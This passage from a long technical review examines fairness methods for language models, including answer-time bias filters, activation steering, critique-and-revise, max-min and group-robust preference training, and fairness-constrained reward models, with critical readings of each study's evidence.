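The CEB results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4 rated the training pairs and the test answers with the same instructions. FairMT measures something different, and BiasFilter still beats the trained baseline there, though nearly half or more of the conversations remain biased. Some results didn't improve at all. Llama 2 agreed with the biased opinion in 88.5% of conversations that required a fixed answer format, with or without the filter.

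Cheng and colleagues measure answer quality by perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable, and by the variety of word pairs. Both stayed about the same or improved for most models, although Mistral's perplexity on CEB continuations rose from 6.0 to 8.5. Neither measure can detect an answer that is fluent and fair but useless. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method adds delay but don't report how much. With eight candidates at each step, the model writes about eight times as much text as the user receives.

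### Shifting the model's internal activations

FairSteer needs only one draft because it intervenes inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its activation. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that a linear classifier can separate the middle-layer activations behind biased and unbiased answers with over 90% accuracy.

FairSteer computes its steering vector v from 110 pairs of prompts that are identical except for the answer at the end, which is stereotyped in one and neutral in the other. The vector is the average activation for the neutral versions minus the average for the stereotyped ones. While the model answers, FairSteer's classifier uses the activation a of the latest token at one chosen layer to estimate the probability that the answer is unbiased. If the probability is below one half, by any margin, FairSteer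 replaces a with a + v before the remaining layers run. Otherwise it leaves a unchanged.

The main test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about pairs of people, where the right answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information. Across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 11 to 25 points. Llama 3 8B went from 71% to 90%, and its bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 13.6 to 1.5. But Li and colleagues took 58,492 examples from BBQ, as many as it has questions, and trained the classifier on all but the fifth they held back for validation, so it had probably seen most of the test.

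The gains are smaller outside BBQ. On UNQOVER, another set of questions, Llama 3 improved from 21% to 58%, while a prompting method reached almost 100%. In open-ended text from CEB, the bias rating given by GPT-4 fell by less than one point for three of the six models and by 2 to 6 points for the others. Llama 3's rating fell only from 19.4 to 19.2, and BiasFilter achieved far more on the same model and benchmark.

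General ability hardly changed. The largest loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.4 points. This is partly because the training data labelled more than 10,000 MMLU examples as unbiased, but scores on two science tests outside the training data also barely changed. FairSteer needs its classifier to choose which answers to correct. When Li and colleagues applied the vector to every answer, Llama 3's accuracy on BBQ fell to 62%, below the unmodified model. Classifiers trained on one kind of bias usually scored below 80% on the others, so FairSteer may miss prejudices missing from its training data.

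Li and colleagues did not measure how much the correction slows the model, but one classification and one vector addition per token should take almost no compute compared with running a model with billions of parameters.

### Asking the model to revise

Raheem compared three ways of correcting a model through text alone, using GPT-4o-mini as a judge to score fairness and fluency from 0 to 1. In the simplest method, the model generates eight words to fill a blank and the judge picks the best. In critique-and-revise, the judge explains what is wrong with any word that scores below 0.8 for fairness, and the model tries again, up to five times. In the third method, the model checks its own word against eight written principles.

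The test had 100 English and 100 Urdu sentences with a blank that invites a stereotype. These are the English fairness scores:

| Model | Unmodified | Best of eight | Critique-and-revise | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

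Critique-and-revise also raised fluency for all four models. Its lead in fairness is probably exaggerated, because the same judge produced both the critiques and the final scores.

Correcting longer text was harder. Raheem had the models continue ten prompts for 20 words each, with a correction step after every word. GPT-4o-mini's fairness rose from 0.46 to about 0.65, but the small models' sentences became incoherent, and Llama's fluency fell as low as 0.14. Critique-and-revise with GPT-4o-mini took 1.08 calls to the model and 1.15 to the judge per word, compared with one call normally. Raheem also tried a quick check that lets harmless words through. It reduced total calls for the other two methods but raised them for critique-and-revise from 2.23 to 2.72 per word, because few words had needed revision.

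In one of the ten prompts, nurses turn to look at a new lead surgeon. The unmodified model continued with "him" and scored 0.3 for fairness, while critique-and-revise produced "her" and scored 1.0. A model that always wrote "her" would also score 1.0, but it would be as one-sided as before. Scoring one answer at a time can catch an insult or an explicit stereotype, but not a gap between groups, which appears only across many answers. BiasFilter also misses such gaps, and none of these methods enforces demographic parity. Raheem says this kind of correction doesn't fix the underlying problem.

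### Agents that don't use language

An August 2026 paper with a similar name concerns a different kind of system. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, work with small agents that act in simulated environments, not with language models. Their agents learned to maximise a total reward, such as the combined populations of two endangered species. A separate network then estimates how much each action a would contribute to a welfare function that favours the worst-off species, and the method reweights the agent's choices:

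new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(estimated welfare of a / β)

This has the same form as the exact solution of RLHF. The network also tracks past rewards, because the fair action depends on them. For example, if one species has 10 units and the other has 2, the next unit should go to the second.

In the conservation task, the corrected agents had the most equal populations and the highest minimum, ahead of agents trained for fairness from the start. Correction failed in a task with four crops, where the worst-off crop's reward rose only from 0.01 to 0.03. An agent trained for fairness with PPO raised that reward to 52, but with a lower total (483 against 804). Fairness training with two other algorithms also failed.

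The failure probably happens because the network estimates welfare assuming that the agent will return to its old policy after the next action. Walking towards a neglected crop then appears to have no benefit, because the agent would turn back under that policy. RMOD's value functions similarly assume that the unmodified model will finish the answer.

### Fast to change, slow to run

Karmakar and colleagues tested whether a rule applied at answer time can be changed immediately. In their system, Swiss-Knife, a small model drafts seven candidates for the next step of an answer. Three adapters (small sets of add-on weights) score the candidates for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, none of which measures fairness between groups. The system then compares the candidates in pairs and samples one of the strongest. Replacing an adapter takes 0.05 milliseconds.

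Overall quality improved, with a combined score of 0.80 against 0.75 for the unmodified model, though safety fell from 0.975 to 0.964. But the answers barely responded to the weights given to each objective. Across seven weightings, the combined score varied by 0.028, compared with 0.030 for the unmodified model, which ignores the weights. The honesty score was 0.65 with all the weight on honesty and 0.68 with all of it on harmlessness. An operator can change the weights instantly, but this doesn't change the behaviour much. A standard that no existing adapter covers also requires training a new adapter, much as a new kind of bias would require more training for BiasFilter.

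Generation itself becomes much slower. The times below are for 100 tokens, converted from tokens per second for the Qwen model.

| Method | Unmodified model | With the method | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD, Gemma 2B | 0.32 s | 3.28 s | 10 times |
| Same procedure with ordinary weights | 0.32 s | 3.14 s | 10 times |
| Best of 16 complete answers | 0.32 s | 1.0 s | 3 times |
| Swiss-Knife, Qwen 7B | 4.1 s | 47 s | 11.5 times |
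| ARGS, which adds a reward to each token's score | 4.1 s | 25 s | 6 times |
| MOD, which mixes several models' predictions | 4.1 s | 12 s | 3 times |

The max-min calculation takes only 0.14 seconds of RMOD's time. Nearly all the rest goes on writing and scoring candidates, which RMOD must repeat for every answer, whereas a training run happens once.

### Replies from those who favour training

Correcting answers after training may be the only option for users who can't retrain a model, but it always requires something extra. Supporters of training object that these methods need access to the model's internals or several candidate answers. FairSteer needs the internals, so customers of a closed API can't use it. BiasFilter works from text alone and reduced bias in GPT-4o, but it needs many candidates. Critique-and-revise needs neither, since it rarely requires a second attempt, but it does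 need a capable judge.

A more serious objection is that a filter can only choose among the answers the model produces. If one answer in a hundred is fair, 16 independent attempts will include a fair one only 15% of the time. Real candidates are also less varied than independent attempts. Raheem found that the small models produced nearly the same word eight times, which explains why choosing among the candidates didn't help.

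In principle RLHF has the same limit, because its exact solution also only reweights the reference policy's answers, but it can reweight them much more strongly. Choosing the best of 16 complete answers can make any given answer at most 16 times as likely, while in RLHF with β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Choosing passage by passage narrows the difference because the choices compound. On Son and colleagues' reward measure, choosing among four candidates for each 16-token passage beat choosing among 16 complete answers. The objection doesn't apply to FairSteer or critique-and-revise, which change what the model writes. Llama 3.2 gained nothing from choosing among eight words but gained 0.36 from a critique.

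The last objection is that people who download open weights can run the model without the correction. Benchmark results can't resolve this objection, because the downloaded model is the uncorrected one. It matters less for a company that serves a model only through its own API, where users can't remove the correction. Anyone with open weights can also fine-tune away trained-in fairness, but that takes deliberate effort, whereas a correction applied after training is absent unless someone adds it.

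Son and colleagues avoided the problem by generating RMOD answers to 16,000 prompts and fine-tuning Gemma to imitate them. The resulting model won 57.9% of comparisons, close to RMOD's 59.1%, and ran at the original speed. The correction is then part of the model's weights wherever they are used, but changing it means training again.

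## Does worst-group training help the groups it is meant to help?

In their developers' own tests, MaxMin-RLHF, SharedRep-RLHF and group-robust DPO usually raised the scores of groups that a simpler method served badly. Most of the groups in those tests were artificial. Some were GPT-4 following a one-sentence instruction, and others were formulas that scored text for length or tone. Artificial groups make it easy to check whether a method recovers the preferences researchers put in, but they are a weaker guide to how well it works for people, who contradict themselves and disagree with other members of their group.

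### GPT-4 as rater and judge

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small early language model. The majority group, which supplied 80% of the comparisons, always chose the more positive review, and the minority always chose the shorter one. GPT-2 wrote positive but long reviews when trained on a single reward, and positive, short reviews when trained with MaxMin-RLHF. A review can easily be both positive and short, so the two groups' preferences barely conflicted. The same is true of a small navigation test in which a vehicle delivers goods to two groups, because one route can serve both.

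The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with opposite preferences. In the first pair, one group wanted answers suited to an elementary school pupil and the other wanted answers suited to a PhD student in the field. The second pair was split between concise and very informative answers, and the third between friendly and unfriendly ones. GPT-4 simulated all the raters, with 40 in each group.

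Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a single reward model on different mixes of raters from the school and PhD groups. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons in which the reward model scored the rater's choice higher.

| School-level raters per PhD-level rater | Accuracy for school group (majority) | Accuracy for PhD group (minority) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
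| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss in accuracy for the minority occurs at small imbalances. When the majority is only twice as large, the reward model does no better than random guessing for the minority, and at ten to one it is wrong more often than right. All the figures are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests 250 test comparisons per group and a sampling error of about three points, so the fall is far too large to be chance.

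A developer who tests the reward model on data with the same mix as the training data would see no decline in overall accuracy. Weighted by the number of raters, it is 68.6% for the balanced data and 68.9% for the ten-to-one data.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of the original Tulu2, using each group's instruction to judge them. The table shows how often the trained policy won. In each pair, the group that was larger in the unbalanced runs comes first.

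| Training | School / PhD | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8% / 44.0% | 55.6% / 51.7% | 55.6% / 48.9% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8% / 48.0% | 52.1% / 49.4% | 58.1% / 46.7% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

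Compared with the ten-to-one models, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's. But the test had only 50 prompts, so a single answer changes a win rate by two points, and each win rate has a sampling error of about seven points. The average minority gain of 11.8 points is about twice its sampling error if the three pairs count as independent tests.

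The comparison is also uneven. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the raters behind their MaxMin-RLHF reward models as evenly divided between the two groups, and they report only one MaxMin-RLHF result per pair. MaxMin-RLHF therefore seems to have been trained on balanced data, unlike most of the baselines. The fairer baseline is the single reward model trained on a 1:1 mix. MaxMin-RLHF scored higher than this baseline for all six groups, but five of the six leads were under three points, or about one answer each. The lead for the PhD group was eight points.

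If those leads are real, the max-min rule is probably not the main reason for them. With two groups of equal size, a single reward model already gives both the same weight. But it can't learn strong preferences from contradictory ratings, because they cancel out and leave small differences in reward. Separate reward models avoid this. Training on the average of the two separate reward models would help isolate the effect of the max-min rule, but Chakraborty and colleagues compare MaxMin-RLHF only with single-reward models. Their results are evidence for learning the groups' preferences separately, but provide little evidence about which rule should combine them.

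GPT-4 also produced the training labels and the final verdicts. If it misjudges what a school pupil can understand, the policy will learn that mistake and the evaluation will score it favorably.

### What happens when the minority is small

A balanced dataset doesn't test the case that worries egalitarians most, a group that supplies few of the ratings. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review test with minority shares from 1% to 20%. The smaller the minority, the worse MaxMin-RLHF's reviews suited it. The minority came near parity with the majority only when its share reached about 20%, and the original test had used 20%. A policy that learned from the true scoring formulas did much better, which suggests that poor reward estimates caused the gap.

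SharedRep-RLHF, which pools data across groups to learn the traits they share, is meant to fix this. Mukherjee and colleagues compared it with MaxMin-RLHF on three tasks with simulated preferences:

- In film reviews by GPT-2, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority's score was 70% positive tone and 30% brevity.
- In school maths problems, answered by a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, correctness made up 20% of both groups' scores. The rest was brevity for the majority and step-by-step Socratic explanation for the minority.
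- In dialogue with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the minority cared only about helpfulness. The majority's score was 30% helpfulness and 70% harmlessness.

The table gives average scores on each group's own formula.

| Task and minority share | Minority: MaxMin / SharedRep | Majority: MaxMin / SharedRep |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 1% | 0.590 / 0.687 | 0.445 / 0.693 |
| Film reviews, 10% | 0.647 / 0.706 | 0.592 / 0.767 |
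| Film reviews, 20% | 0.673 / 0.725 | 0.523 / 0.750 |
| Maths, 1% | 0.239 / 0.310 | 0.405 / 0.598 |
| Maths, 10% | 0.194 / 0.293 | 0.574 / 0.587 |
| Maths, 15% | 0.317 / 0.277 | 0.538 / 0.530 |
| Maths, 20% | 0.296 / 0.270 | 0.522 / 0.599 |
| Dialogue, 1% | −0.038 / 0.017 | −0.119 / −0.329 |

On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF scored higher than MaxMin-RLHF for both groups at every minority share. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the minority's scores, but under MaxMin-RLHF the majority scored lower than the minority. The max-min standard judges a method by its lowest group score, which rose from 0.445 to 0.687 at a 1% minority share, a larger gain than the one they highlight.

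Mukherjee and colleagues also counted how often each policy outscored one trained on the true reward formulas. For the minority on film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF won 21% to 28% of the time and SharedRep-RLHF 25% to 32%. Equally good policies would each win about half the time, so errors in the learned rewards still hurt both methods considerably. For the majority, when the minority's share was 1%, SharedRep-RLHF had a much higher average score than MaxMin-RLHF but won less often (21% against 27%). This can happen if SharedRep-RLHF's reviews are consistently a little worse than those of the policy trained on the true formulas, while MaxMin-RLHF's vary widely in quality. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest instead that MaxMin-RLHF's higher win rate may reflect a bias towards the majority, but that seems inconsistent with the majority's lower average score under MaxMin-RLHF.

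The maths results are mixed. At a 5% minority share, SharedRep-RLHF doubled the minority's score, from 0.137 to 0.288, and raised its win rate from 5% to 25%. At 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF did better for the minority on both measures. SharedRep-RLHF led on win rate at only three of the five shares, although Mukherjee and colleagues write that it "again dominates" on that measure. It is plausible that MaxMin-RLHF would overtake it at larger shares, since a group with enough data of its own gains little from other people's. But SharedRep-RLHF's minority score was highest at a 1% share and lowest at 20%, which is stranger, because more data about a group should help a method serve it. The printed margins of error, about 0.002, are too small to explain this, but they may leave out variation between training runs.

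In dialogue, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score by 0.055 and lowered the majority's by 0.21. The majority already had the lower score, so the method reduced the worst group's score, which a max-min objective is meant to raise. Win rates in dialogue differed by only one or two points in either direction.

It is also unclear why sharing helps in these tests. Each had only two groups, and Mukherjee and colleagues used at least two shared traits (two for film reviews and dialogue, 16 for maths). In their linear theory, this doesn't restrict the model, because one trait can be the majority's entire reward and the other the minority's. A perfectly fitted shared model is then the same as two separate models, so the gains must come from how training works in practice, for example from a layer that learns from everybody's data over a few passes. Sharing would restrict the model if there were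 many groups and few traits, so an experiment of that kind would be a better test of the theory. Mukherjee and colleagues also chose the number of traits for film reviews and dialogue after seeing how different values scored, an advantage that MaxMin-RLHF didn't have.

### Groups that are hard to learn

A group can do badly even when it supplies plenty of data. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with group-robust DPO on a synthetic problem with two groups, eight possible actions and 300 comparisons, and ran the experiment 20 times. They compared their method with ordinary DPO and with fixed reweighting, which weights each comparison in inverse proportion to its group's size.

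When the groups differed only in size (20% against 80%), fixed reweighting did almost as well as the robust method, and in one version the two performed identically. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, fixed reweighting had no effect, while the robust method reduced the worst group's loss. The robust method's advantage was usually clearest when the groups differed in both size and difficulty. These results fit what Ramesh and colleagues expected, that their method offers little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. They also suggest that a developer who worries only about small groups could use the simpler reweighting.

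A lower loss for the worst-served group didn't always mean better choices. Ramesh and colleagues also measured how much reward that group lost when the model picked the wrong action. They tested identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and the rejected answer. In some set-ups, robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but picked worse actions. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model had learned accidents of the training data. Robust DPO did not have this problem and made the smallest errors overall.

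To test the robust method on a language model, they took multiple-choice survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. They trained Gemma-2B to prefer each country's most popular answer to another picked at random, using only the IPO version of the method. Averaged over five runs, it gave the worst-served country a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO, and it narrowed the gaps between countries. Each country's test set was a tenth of its questions, so one question changes accuracy by about three points for China and more than one point for Japan.

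The algorithm gave extra weight to the second and fifth groups. These are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order in which Ramesh and colleagues list the countries. Japan had the most data of the five, and China, which had the least, was not among the worst served. The model had already done poorly on the two weighted groups before preference training began, so in this test the weights made up for difficulty more than for a shortage of data.

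The prompt also named the country, so the experiment shows that weighting can help a model learn several countries' views, but it doesn't test how to choose one answer for people who disagree.

### Groups that an algorithm has to find

Survey data record each respondent's country, but most preference data have no such group label. In the Tulu2 experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues' sorting procedure placed every simulated rater in the right group after four rounds. This was an easy case because all the raters in a group followed the same instruction, there were only two groups, and the procedure was set to find two.

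Gopinadh and colleagues also wrote the preferences in their simulation themselves, but they had less success. They created 60 raters who judged answers to 20 prompts. A third favoured answers of 20 to 35 words, a third favoured 60 to 90 words, and the rest favoured technical answers of 40 to 60 words. The raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. The clustering method was given the average length of the answers each rater chose, which should have made the groups easy to identify, but it scored only 0.44 on the adjusted Rand index. This index measures agreement with the true groups, and random sorting scores about 0 while perfect sorting scores 1.

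Separate reward models for the clusters still predicted choices more accurately than a single model did (67.9% against 46.9%). This is weak evidence about minorities because the three groups were equal in size, even though one was called the majority. The single model also did worse than random guessing, so part of the gain may come from a poor baseline. Gopinadh and colleagues trained only reward models, not a policy.

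A sorting procedure can also split people who have the same preferences into separate groups. Suppose everyone in a population picks A over B nine times in ten, and each person makes three comparisons. A developer runs MaxMin-RLHF's procedure with two groups. One stable result puts the 73% of people who picked A every time in one group, and the 27% who picked B at least once in the other. The groups differ only by luck, but the reward model fitted to the second gives A just a 63% chance of winning. With β = 1, a uniform reference policy and rewards centred on zero, max-min training would optimise for the second group and give A 63% of the time. Ordinary RLHF would give A 90% of the time, which everyone in the population would prefer.

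More comparisons per person make such accidents easier to detect, because a developer can check whether the groups predict choices that weren't used to form them. Developers could also ask people what they want from an answer and group them by their replies.

### High loss from careless ratings

Group-robust DPO can keep adding weight to a group whose loss can't fall any further because its members rate carelessly. Suppose two groups of equal size both prefer A nine times in ten, but members of one group answer at random a third of the time. They then pick A only 77% of the time, so their lowest possible loss is 0.54, compared with 0.33 for the careful group. Once the policy fits both groups as well as possible, another 100 steps at the earlier example's step size of 0.1 would give the careless group about 90% of the weight. The policy could then reduce that group's training loss only by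 memorising individual verdicts.

Real raters are noisy enough for this to matter. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had scored the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of these pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, a survey research term for an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question.

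In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, 17% of the scores for reworded versions of the same request differed by more than 30 points. That figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, and people may have seen differences in meaning that the researchers did not. But the PRISM examples include exact repeats, where rewording can't explain the differences.

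Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistent raters were. A demographic group is therefore unlikely to look neglected merely because its members are careless. The risk is greater with methods that infer groups from the ratings, because they may put the inconsistent raters in a group of their own.

Removing the inconsistent raters changes which content is judged harmful. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters rated content 13 points more harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 19% of prompts. Filtering the data this way also makes the model stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

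Groups may also disagree because they understand the question differently. When asked which answer is more helpful, one person may choose the more informative answer and another the more comforting one. Repeating the question won't reveal this, because each person would give the same answer again. If two groups differ only in how they read "helpful", clearer instructions would remove the conflict, whereas max-min training would compromise between them as if their preferences differed.

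### Disagreement inside a group

Worst-group training protects a group's average reward, but some members of the group can still get nothing. Suppose one group always wants answer A. In the other, 60% want B and 40% want C, and everybody values their favourite at 1 and the other answers at 0. With no KL penalty, the max-min policy gives A 37.5% of the time and B 62.5% of the time, so both groups average 0.375. It never gives C, because replacing any C with B would raise the second group's average. If the developer listed the supporters of B and C as separate groups, the policy would give each answer a third of the time.

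The survey experiment has this problem in its training data. For each question, Ramesh and colleagues counted the country's most popular option as the right answer. If 40% of Egyptians chose one option, 35% another and 25% a third, a model that always predicts the first would score 100% for Egypt but match the choice of only 40% of Egyptians. The robust method can therefore raise Egypt's score without helping the other 60%.

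Dividing people into finer groups reduces this problem but makes the others worse. Smaller groups have less data, so chance differences between them are more likely to look real. In the extreme case, each person is a group, and the max-min rule favors the person with the most unusual ratings.

### A trial with real raters

A trial that could settle the question would recruit people from groups chosen in advance for a stated reason, and also ask them what they want from an answer. Each person would judge many pairs of answers. Some pairs would return in a later session, some with the order reversed and some with the prompt reworded, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. These repeats would help distinguish careless raters from groups with firm preferences, since members of the careless group described above would give the same verdict twice only 64% of the time.

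The researchers would then draw training sets of equal size from these ratings, with the minority's share at 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, and train several kinds of model on each:

- a single reward on the pooled data, with and without extra weight for small groups
- separate reward models, trained on their average
- the same separate reward models, trained with the max-min rule
- a shared reward model like SharedRep-RLHF's, also with the max-min rule

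Comparing the average rule with the max-min rule on the same reward models would isolate the effect of the rule. Running each method with the true groups and with inferred groups would show how much sorting errors worsen the results. Each model would need several training runs, since the maths results suggest that a single run can be misleading.

Members of each group who had rated nothing during training would judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Reliably detecting that a group prefers one model 55% of the time takes about 780 independent judgments from that group. With 50 judgments, as in the Tulu2 test, the preference would have to be about 70% or more to be detected reliably. The researchers should also report how many members of each group preferred the new model, because a group's average can improve while some of its members are worse off.

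The max-min rule would succeed if the worst-off group preferred answers from a model trained with it to those from a model trained on the average, even when the group was small and the algorithm had to identify it. The rule would be unnecessary if simple reweighting satisfied the group just as well. If the gains disappeared when the algorithm had to infer the groups, developers would first need to find out which groups their raters belong to.

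## Do fair rewards produce fair answers?

Researchers have good evidence that reward models treat groups unequally, and some evidence that a fairness constraint reduces the differences. They know much less about whether a language model trained on the fairer reward writes fairer answers, because most experiments test only the reward model.

### Unequal scores for eight academic fields

To look for unfairness in the reward itself, Song and colleagues needed text of equal quality from different groups of people. They took 2,000 papers from each of eight academic fields, including physics, economics and quantitative finance, excluding papers listed under more than one. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper's title, and the answer was the paper's published abstract. Eight reward models scored all 16,000 abstracts. Seven had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Nvidia's Nemotron had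 340 billion.

In every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had significantly different average scores, but with so many abstracts, a significance test can detect very small differences. The published test statistics imply that a paper's field accounts for about 3% to 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the model.

Song and colleagues conclude that the best reward models are the fairest, because the top two on RewardBench, a public ranking, had the smallest gaps. But they divide each model's largest gap by its average score, an average that depends on an arbitrary constant in the model's rewards. One model has a gap of −112% because its average score is negative. The significance test gives a different ranking, in which Nemotron, first on RewardBench, has the second-strongest differences between fields.

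Academic fields, unlike races or genders, are not protected groups, and a gap in reward scores between economists and physicists is weak evidence of one between women and men. Song and colleagues assume the abstracts are equal in quality because experts wrote them, so all should get full marks for correctness and coherence. But reward models also respond to length and style, and conventions for both differ between fields. Five of the other seven models scored the fields much as Nemotron did, which could reflect a shared bias or a real difference in how the abstracts read.

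Another problem is that each field has its own prompts and, as Demir and colleagues pointed out, rewards for different prompts have no common scale. If a reward model subtracted two points from every answer to an economics prompt, the test would show a large gap, but the trained policy would be the same.

### Agreement with real groups of raters

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using real demographic groups and comparing answers to the same prompt. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from around the world rated chatbot answers and described themselves. Li and colleagues measured how often each of nine reward models ranked two answers in the same order as the person who rated them. The table shows the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement, for six of the nine attributes they studied.

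| Attribute | Smallest and largest gap among the nine models, in points | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |

The gaps for religion are probably inflated, because some religious groups are small and the highest and lowest of many noisy averages can lie far apart by chance. One model had a 10-point gap by religion that wasn't statistically significant. The tests also somewhat overstate significance, because they treat several comparisons from one person as independent. But the differences by ethnicity and location recur in nearly every model. Careless rating probably doesn't explain them, because Ghafouri and colleagues found almost no link between raters' demographic traits and their consistency.

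In a second test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, then scored the answers. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33, Muslim answers −7.08 and Buddhist answers −7.23. The generated answers may be stereotypes of what members of these groups would say. But because they answer the same questions, the gap in scores would affect a policy, and strongly if β is small.

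Li and colleagues also propose a remedy, FaRM, which fine-tunes a reward model to give such answers equal scores. It reduced the average gap in agreement from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in another. Both models became less accurate, which may explain part of the reduction, because a model that scored at random would agree with every group half the time. Li and colleagues did not train a policy with the fine-tuned reward models.

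### FARO on questions that invite stereotypes

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM with FARO, which limits how much better a reward model predicts one group's choices than another's. They started from three small chat models, the largest with just under four billion parameters, and enforced one constraint per run.

Their main test was BBQ, the multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. In one question, a man carrying papers and a man in a wheelchair enter a lawyer's office, and the model must say who was unable to understand the discussion. Nothing in the text indicates who, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. On ambiguous questions like this one, BBQ's standard bias score is the percentage of answers that follow the stereotype minus the percentage that go against it. The table gives the bias score first, then accuracy.

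| Model | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.73 / 63.91% | 6.81 / 63.20% | 12.96 / 63.72% | 10.55 / 62.86% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 / 42.14% | 9.15 / 46.55% | 10.86 / 44.01% | 9.01 / 45.92% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 11.44 / 58.97% | 9.11 / 59.18% | 10.87 / 57.66% | 8.04 / 58.91% |

Bias fell in all nine runs. The largest fall was for Gemma under demographic parity, but more than half of it came from guesses against the stereotype, which are as unfounded as guesses that follow it. Gemma's accuracy barely changed, so it still guessed on more than a third of the questions. The bias and accuracy figures together imply that answers following the stereotype fell from about 25% to 22%, while answers against it rose from 11% to 15%. Phi's smaller improvement is more convincing because Phi gave the right answer more often.

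A bigger weakness is that Choi and colleagues report no reward model trained on the same PRISM data without a constraint. They compare FARO with the original language models, and for Gemma they take the original's scores from published results instead of running the test themselves. Training on PRISM could therefore have reduced the bias by itself. This is quite plausible, because FARO's constraint equalises accuracy across groups of raters, whereas BBQ measures stereotypes about the people in the questions. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* adds to the doubt, because its reward models also showed smaller differences between types of bias on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentences containing social stereotypes, without any demographic constraint.

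Choi and colleagues say that bias fell along with the measured unfairness of the reward. The correlation between the two reductions is 0.68 across the nine runs, but it drops to 0.42 without Gemma's demographic parity run. For Qwen, the counterfactual constraint reduced bias the most, although it reduced its own fairness measure by only 0.09.

A test on US census data, where the task was to predict who has a job, did include an unconstrained baseline. FARO cut the demographic parity gap from 0.037 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy, while adjusting the baseline's predictions afterwards cut it only to 0.026. This is decent evidence that FARO can enforce its constraint on a classifier, but the test involved no language model.

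The other language test used HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention people of many backgrounds. The original model wrote ten answers to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and a separate classifier rated its toxicity. With FARO's rewards, Gemma's chosen answers were between 19% and 46% as toxic as answers taken without selection. For Phi and Qwen the figure was between 91% and nearly 100%, so selection hardly reduced toxicity. Lower overall toxicity also doesn't show that the model treats groups alike.

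Both tests used the reward model to select among existing answers. On BBQ, the highest-scoring option was the answer, and on HolisticBias the model reranked ten samples, much like the answer-time filters described earlier. RLHF can reweight answers much more strongly than reranking can, and it can lead the policy to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. A reward that gives fair results in reranking may therefore give quite different results when used to train a policy.

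### The sweep over β

One of FARO's experiments seems to go further. Choi and colleagues varied β for Gemma with the demographic parity reward and plotted unfairness against accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions. They present the results as support for their theorem that fairness carries over from the reward to the policy.

Neither version of the paper describes how these policies were trained, or whether any were. Both give learning rates and batch sizes, but no reinforcement learning algorithm, number of steps or set of training prompts. Training may not have been necessary, because with three options per question the exact solution can be computed directly from the original model's probabilities and the rewards. That calculation would be sensible, but it would assume perfect optimisation, which a real training run might not achieve.

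The interpretation of the results also differs between the two versions. The 2026 paper describes the trade-off as particularly robust for β between 0.03 and 0.1. In the earlier draft, Choi and colleagues say they were surprised by how sensitive the results were to β, and give 0.05, which is within that range, as their example.

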